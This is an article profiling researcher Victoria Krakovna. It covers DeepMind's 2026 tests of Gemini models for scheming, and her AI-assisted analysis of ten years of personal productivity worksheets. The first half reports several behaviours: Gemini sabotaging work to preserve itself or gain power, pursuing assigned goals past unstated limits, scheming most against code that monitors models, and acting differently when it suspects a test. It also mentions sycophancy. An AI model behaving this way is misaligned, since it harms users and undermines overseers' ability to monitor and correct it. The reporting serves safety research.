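According to her MATS profile, Krakovna currently focuses on deceptive alignment and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model has the wrong goals. Control is the second line of defence in DeepMind's 2025 plan. If training fails to produce an aligned model, Shah and colleagues want developers to treat the model like an untrusted insider at a company, restricting its access and monitoring its work.

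DeepMind's earlier tests, including a 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), measured whether models could scheme. A model that can't scheme is safe in this respect whatever its goals. As models improve, researchers can rely less on this inability and have to find out whether a model would scheme if it could.

In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026), Krakovna and her colleagues described two ways to test whether AI models tend to scheme. The first is *Gram*, an automated audit that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) developed from an existing tool called Petri. One AI model, the auditor, simulates a workplace with users, files and software tools, and the model being tested works there as an agent. Gram has 17 scenarios that give the agent some incentive to commit sabotage. In some, sabotage would help the agent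 preserve itself or gain power, and in others it would help the agent finish a legitimate task in a way the user didn't intend.

Petri's auditor often nudged the agent toward misbehaviour, sometimes by writing misaligned reasoning into the agent's own reply. Lindner and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the auditor only simulates the setting and watches. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of these simulations, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. Because the scenarios tempt the model to misbehave, these rates don't estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

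The researchers traced most of the sabotage to two behaviors. Sometimes Gemini identified a scenario as fiction and played the villain. At other times it pursued its assigned goal too hard and ignored limits the user hadn't stated. The second behavior seemed to get stronger in more capable models, which is the more worrying finding for anyone who wants to let an agent do real work unsupervised.

A separate AI investigator then rebuilt some of the cases in a fixed form and changed one detail at a time. In one case, a Gemini model was summarizing a budget spreadsheet that contained a recommendation to replace the model. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Making the cases more realistic and reducing the nudges generally brought the rates close to zero.

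One of the researchers argued that a model this sensitive to particular phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid all of them. He was answering a reader who suggested that the prompts were to blame and the model was fine. He also wasn't sure how much a readiness to play a misaligned AI differs from being very close to becoming one. The sabotage harms the code's owner equally in either case, but the cause matters a lot to whoever has to fix the problem.

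The second method is a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a realistic chance to misbehave that an aligned model would have no reason to take. The DeepMind team used real tasks in its internal safety code, either reviewing a series of changes or writing a feature, and did not plant any weaknesses in the code. Some of the code monitored models like the one doing the task, so a scheming model would have an obvious motive to tamper with it. The tests ran in simulation, separate from the live systems.

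The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash. None schemed without special prompting. The researchers then added "agency" prompts, which encourage a model to pursue goals or reflect on its situation. When the models had no hidden goal, only two of the ten prompt variants led to any scheming, and only in 3.1 Pro Preview.

They also gave models hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models, to check that the tests could detect scheming. When prompted in these ways, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more than usual in every honeypot. It schemed most often in the tasks involving code that monitors models like itself.

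Unprompted misbehavior in these tests is strong evidence that a model is misaligned, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is aligned. Even 300 runs with no misbehavior would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, which could mean many incidents a day for an agent that does thousands of tasks. The check with hidden goals shows that the tests detect models acting on instructions, but a model that had developed its own goal in training might be more careful about when it acted.

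*AutoHoney*, a related 2026 study that planted honeypots in four production codebases, gives another reason for caution about prompted schemers. Its prompted models schemed at substantial rates for goals as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils, and having a goal mattered more than which goal it was. Models presumably don't have such goals unprompted, so the experiments show a good deal about how far they will go for an assigned goal but little about which goals they have of their own.

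### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognize any of these tests as a test. Anthropic warned that, in the worst case, a scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected an evaluation, so auditors would consistently underestimate the risk. Synthetic environments often contain small giveaways, which is a major reason for using real code.

The DeepMind researchers found little evaluation awareness in their honeypots, and prompts they had added triggered most of it. In the Gram audits, Gemini usually behaved better when it recognized a test, but sometimes it concluded that the test measured its skill at deception and tried to do well. Models in the honeypots also schemed more when they thought the researchers wanted to measure their scheming ability. *AutoHoney* likewise found that awareness usually suppressed scheming, with notable exceptions. So awareness can distort results in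 either direction, depending on what the model thinks the test is for.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found much higher awareness of being evaluated in similar sabotage tests of Anthropic's Claude models. After a reader of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* pointed out the difference, a member of the DeepMind team suggested two reasons for it. The first was that the institute had adapted outside code to resemble Anthropic's internal code, while DeepMind used Google's internal code directly. The second was that Claude models are more aware of evaluations than Gemini models.

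The model and the code could both plausibly explain the difference, but the two sets of tests differ in both, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. Running Claude and Gemini on both kinds of code would separate the two effects. The institute had also shown models an evaluation transcript beside one from real use and asked which was which. The DeepMind team hadn't tried this. One of its researchers expected this method to give higher numbers for Gemini too, but regarded the result as an upper limit, since spotting the test in a pair is easier than suspecting one unprompted.

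### Whether to pause

The reliability of these tests also matters for policy. Krakovna signed the pause letter of March 2023, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed. Krakovna later thought the letter premature and came to favour a conditional pause, which would begin only once a specified condition was met.

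Yudkowsky made the opposite criticism, that the letter did not go far enough. He argued that alignment might take decades to solve and that a sufficiently intelligent misaligned system could end humanity, so the pause should begin at once and have no end date. People can share this view without thinking that the models of 2023 were dangerous, as long as they doubt that a clear warning will arrive in time to act on it.

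DeepMind's own plan supports that doubt. In it, Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration, leaving very little time to notice problems and respond. A conditional pause also needs a trigger, and if that trigger is a test for scheming, a model that recognizes the test could prevent the pause.

On the other hand, a pause in 2023 would have delayed the models that researchers used to develop these tests, and six months is not long to make progress on alignment without those models. Waiting for a trigger before pausing is easier to defend while models still mistake honeypots for ordinary work. If they learn to distinguish the two, the case for stopping early becomes much stronger.

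## Goals and productivity experiments from 2015 to 2026

Krakovna prefers a later pause partly because she expects the next few years to bring more solid evidence of misalignment. She thinks researchers could also make better use of a pause by then, for example by putting AI systems to work on alignment, and she worries that early calls for a pause could amount to crying wolf and use up political will. Her forecast is too vague to grade easily. Evidence of misalignment will almost certainly accumulate as long as labs keep testing their models, but a pause depends on whether that evidence becomes strong enough to persuade governments, and she gave no date or threshold for that.

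### Forecasts and public output

Some of her earlier expectations can now be checked. Her 2022 post on the AGI ruin survey included possible implications for the DeepMind team's own work, and in January 2024 she reported that the team was working on "basically all of these things". That is a good result by a lenient standard, since a team can work on a problem for years without solving it. She also hoped that other groups would repeat the survey, but apparently none did.

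In January 2024, Krakovna expected language models to be one of the safest routes to AGI, at least with respect to the risk of single-minded pursuit of outcomes. The 2026 honeypot tests of Gemini support this forecast, while the overeager pursuit of assigned goals in the Gram audits counts against it. Nobody has built AGI by another route for comparison, so it may never be possible to judge the forecast clearly.

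Krakovna's public writing shows part of what she produced each year. Her page on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, lists 19 posts about AI between September 2018 and August 2023, many of them co-written. The reading times below are the forum's estimates.

| Year | Posts about AI | Total reading time (minutes) | Subject of the longest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from September) | 3 | 6 | The machine learning approach to AI safety |
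| 2019 | 2 | 7 | Goodhart's law |
| 2020 | 3 | 14 | Specification gaming |
| 2021 | 1 | 10 | Optimization in the Game of Life |
| 2022 | 7 | 62 | Published threat models |
| 2023 | 3 | 17 | Power-seeking in trained agents |

More than half of the reading time comes from 2022, when Krakovna turned to threat models. But forum posts are a poor measure of a year's research. 2020 looks fairly quiet by this count, although the future-tasks paper and decoupled approval both date from that year. She also copied several pieces from her blog to the forum, but the list includes no New Year reviews.

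### Analysing the worksheets

Krakovna explains why her plans slipped in the 2026 essay about her private notes, and many of her explanations come from worksheets of Hamming questions. The Center for Applied Rationality usually had people answer these questions before a group exercise called Hamming Circles. *Appendix* (CFAR!Duncan, 2022), written for the center's handbook, describes four or five people spending 20 to 30 minutes on each person's question, or around two hours for a group of five. In 2026 Krakovna used Claude Opus 5 and Fable to do some of the circle's job. The models lacked the knowledge of her that friends might have, but they could compare her answers from more than ten years.

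She split the work into two conversations because the notes were too long for one. The first had five stages:

1. She uploaded photos of the worksheets, one sheet at a time, for the model to transcribe. It was to mark very illegible words as unclear and not guess at them. Taking the photos was the most laborious part of the whole process.
2. The model looked for patterns in the worksheets alone and put them in tables with a row for each year.
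3. She added her annual and quarterly reviews, then the timeline of events, and asked how they related to each year's answers.
4. The model redrew her diagrams and counted the arrows into and out of each problem. It then drew diagrams for the missing years, with each arrow marked light, medium or heavy.
5. She asked about particular findings in more detail.

The order was sensible because the model had to describe the patterns before receiving the timeline, so it had less chance to fit them to its events. The arrow weights in the fourth stage are less trustworthy because the model estimated them itself.

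Krakovna also questioned the model's reasoning. In one prompt, she said she could see how one part of a loop would increase another, but asked why that should lead to the next. This is a good question to ask about any causal diagram, because people often draw arrows without explaining every step.

In the second conversation, which was about methods, she asked the model to search her notes, including those from coaching, for suggestions that had worked before, and then to identify what had made the ones she had stopped using hard to keep up. She also asked for a list of things that hadn't worked, especially any that came up several times.

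People who track their own lives have long struggled with this kind of analysis. Choe, Lee and colleagues (2014) noted in *Understanding Quantified-Selfers’ Practices in Collecting and Exploring Personal Data* that earlier researchers had found many barriers, including a lack of time and motivation and difficulty in combining and interpreting the data. AI models now help a good deal with combining and interpreting data. They help less with the lack of time, since people still have to do tasks such as photographing old worksheets.

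### Recurring problems at work

Focus and confidence were bottlenecks throughout the period. Krakovna made progress on both, but the problems kept returning from new sources. Among things that would "advance the plot", she listed getting help and advice sooner and delegating more. Her list of things she hadn't felt allowed to care about in the earlier years included mentoring others, which she later did. It often included drawing and writing poetry too, and she still does little of either.

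Krakovna's answers about poor substitutes for what she needed are the most useful for understanding how a research goal slips. She would scroll through social media, choose logistical tasks over open-ended work and hard decisions, or join projects that other people ran. Joining projects is the easiest of these to miss because it doesn't look like procrastination. Joint projects bring deadlines and grateful colleagues, and a researcher could spend a productive year on them without getting to a question of their own. Krakovna found that better systems for reflection and prioritization had improved most of these habits, but that the core issues remained.

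Comparing years also changed her explanation for feeling overwhelmed. She had felt this way when finishing her thesis, and again when balancing research with outreach. Looking at the two periods together, it seemed to her more like a mental habit that could recur whatever she was doing than a result of having too much to do, because the same amount of work felt less overwhelming when she gave herself permission to drop some of it.

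### The two loops

Two of the feedback loops she identified directly concern work. In the judgment loop, she underperforms, judges herself for it, and then performs worse. In the pressure loop, she feels behind and compulsively does a lot of things. She focuses on small tasks, which create more pressure, and she feels even further behind.

The pressure loop is easy to mistake for hard work. A researcher might have a paper to write and forty unanswered messages. Answering messages feels like catching up, and by evening the researcher has answered thirty. But some of the replies have led to new messages, the paper has not progressed, and there is one day less to write it. The researcher has good reason to feel further behind, which makes answering messages even more tempting the next day.

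A little arithmetic shows why loops like these are worth finding. If each trip around a loop multiplies the problem by some number $k$, then after $n$ trips it has grown by a factor of

$$k^n, \quad \text{where } k = a \times b \times c$$

and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of the three links. With $k = 1.1$, the problem is about 60% bigger after five trips. Halving the strength of any one link brings $k$ down to 0.55, and after five trips only about 5% of the problem is left. Real habits don't have link strengths that anyone can measure, but this is why it can be enough to weaken whichever link is easiest to change.

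Krakovna often found the sources in her diagrams, such as a "should" mindset, hard to change directly. The "should" mindset and confidence were in both the 2015 and 2025 diagrams. Excessive effort and working memory were only in the 2015 one, and she thought she had solved most of the problems that had disappeared.

A reader of the essay draws similar diagrams but puts a plus or minus sign on each arrow to check whether a loop reinforces itself. Better performance reduces self-judgment, and more self-judgment reduces performance, so both arrows get a minus. A loop with an even number of minuses reinforces any change, so the judgment loop can also run in the good direction, where one piece of work that goes well makes the next a little easier.

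The loops weakened over the years. Krakovna said that explicit structures for setting priorities had helped with the pressure loop, but the compulsiveness remained, particularly at the computer, where she sometimes caught herself switching tabs for no reason.

### What worked and what failed

Krakovna wanted to make more use of several methods that had worked well. Aiming for a "crappy draft" helped with writer's block. Asking for help as soon as she noticed she was stuck also helped, as did reflecting somewhere else, such as a library, a park or a coffee shop. When she felt stuck or tense, she could sometimes get moving again by writing down what annoyed her.

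She also used aversion factoring, a way to find out why a person keeps avoiding something they would like to do. The person writes down what is good about doing it, what feels bad about it, and any answers to the bad points. For example, a researcher who keeps putting off showing a draft to a colleague might write that the colleague could catch a mistake early, but that the draft is messy and the colleague is busy. The answers might be that a messy draft is easier to change than a finished one and that a busy colleague can say no. Teachers of the method usually use diagrams, but Krakovna found lists easier. She often ended up doing the thing she had been avoiding.

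Most of these methods involve writing. Krakovna explained that "without chain of thought, I am not a general intelligence", referring to the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. She needs to write down tasks before doing them, as well as her decisions and her thoughts about papers and research directions.

The failures are at least as informative, because she had tried some of them several times.

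| What failed | What went wrong | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking out reading time on the work calendar | Project work felt more urgent | No direct replacement, but a block needs other support |
| Closing email and Slack, a workplace chat program | The reasons for getting distracted remained, and she needed information from them | Working on paper without a computer |
| Deleting social media apps | She could open the same sites in a browser | An app that asks her to be intentional when she unlocks her phone |
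| Relying on willpower | It didn't last | Changing the physical surroundings, or attaching the habit to a routine |

Krakovna attaches a habit to a routine by putting it right after something that already happens every day. For example, she meditates after breakfast at work. Regular classes also work for her, so she concluded that she should sign up for a drawing class if she wanted to draw. For habits that do depend on the mind, ruling something out completely works better for her than trying to do less of it, which takes a new decision every time.

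### From closed email to paper

Krakovna replaced her method of closing email and Slack to avoid distraction because it kept failing. Messages were only part of the cause, and the emotional reasons for getting distracted remained after she closed the programs. She also needed information from those programs, so she would reopen them partway through a focus block and see the messages again.

The method required her to resist opening something she sometimes needed for her work, so a stricter rule against opening it would not have helped.

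Avoiding the computer altogether did work. She would read a printed paper or reflect in a notebook. She has to decide what to print before she starts, so she is less likely to need the computer halfway through. Paper also removes the tabs, where the pressure loop was still strongest. The emotional reasons for distraction may be just as strong as before, but to act on them she now has to get up and fetch a laptop.

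Working on paper is best for reading and for thinking about what to do next, which are also the tasks most likely to be skipped in a busy week. Krakovna's reading blocks had failed for that reason, and putting them on the calendar didn't make the computer less tempting. She still needs a computer to run experiments and review code, which a good deal of her recent research involves.

### How strong the evidence is

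All of this is one person's account of her own habits, and she can't know how the same years would have gone without the methods. She was a doctoral student in 2015 and an experienced researcher ten years later, and experience alone might have weakened the judgment loop. Timing could also make a method look more effective than it was, because people tend to try something new when work is going badly, and a very bad week is usually followed by a better one whatever they do.

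She also often changed several things at once. Taking a printed paper to a library changes the device, the place and probably the kind of task, so it's hard to know which change helped. She might learn more about the effect of paper from twenty or thirty randomized sessions than from ten years of notes. Before each session that suited either method, she could toss a coin, work on paper for heads or on a computer with email closed for tails, and then record how much she got done.

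Krakovna's reported failures are more convincing than her reported successes. Her reading blocks often passed without any reading, which is an obvious failure, but it is much harder to tell whether a rough draft got a paper finished that would otherwise have stalled. Some of the successful methods had also lapsed, which suggests that they worked for a while and then became too much trouble. The essay gives no figures for hours worked or goals met that might show how large the benefits were.

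Using models to help choose the patterns adds another difficulty, because a model asked to find patterns in a decade of notes will nearly always produce some. Krakovna also stated one of her own principles, that lasting habits usually go with a routine, before asking for others, which may have influenced the answers. Her coaching notes begin only in 2022, so methods from recent years were more likely to appear.

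Flattery is a risk too. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined how often Claude responded with excessive validation or praise to requests for personal guidance, which made up roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations. An overly agreeable model might tell a user, "Your problems have become weaker over time." Krakovna could check that finding against her original answers, and she did report problems that had persisted, so the analysis wasn't simply flattering. A harder test would be to shuffle the dates on the worksheets and ask again. If the model still found steady improvement, there would be little reason to trust the original finding.

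The reader who draws signed diagrams had kept similar notes for about a decade, but had never thought a full analysis worth the trouble of assembling them. Krakovna called the process "fairly generalizable" and pointed out that most people would have fewer notes, which would take less time to prepare. She also added her prompts to the essay. Other people can easily copy the prompts, but if she is right that the range of years matters most, it is harder to reproduce her record of answering the same questions since 2015.
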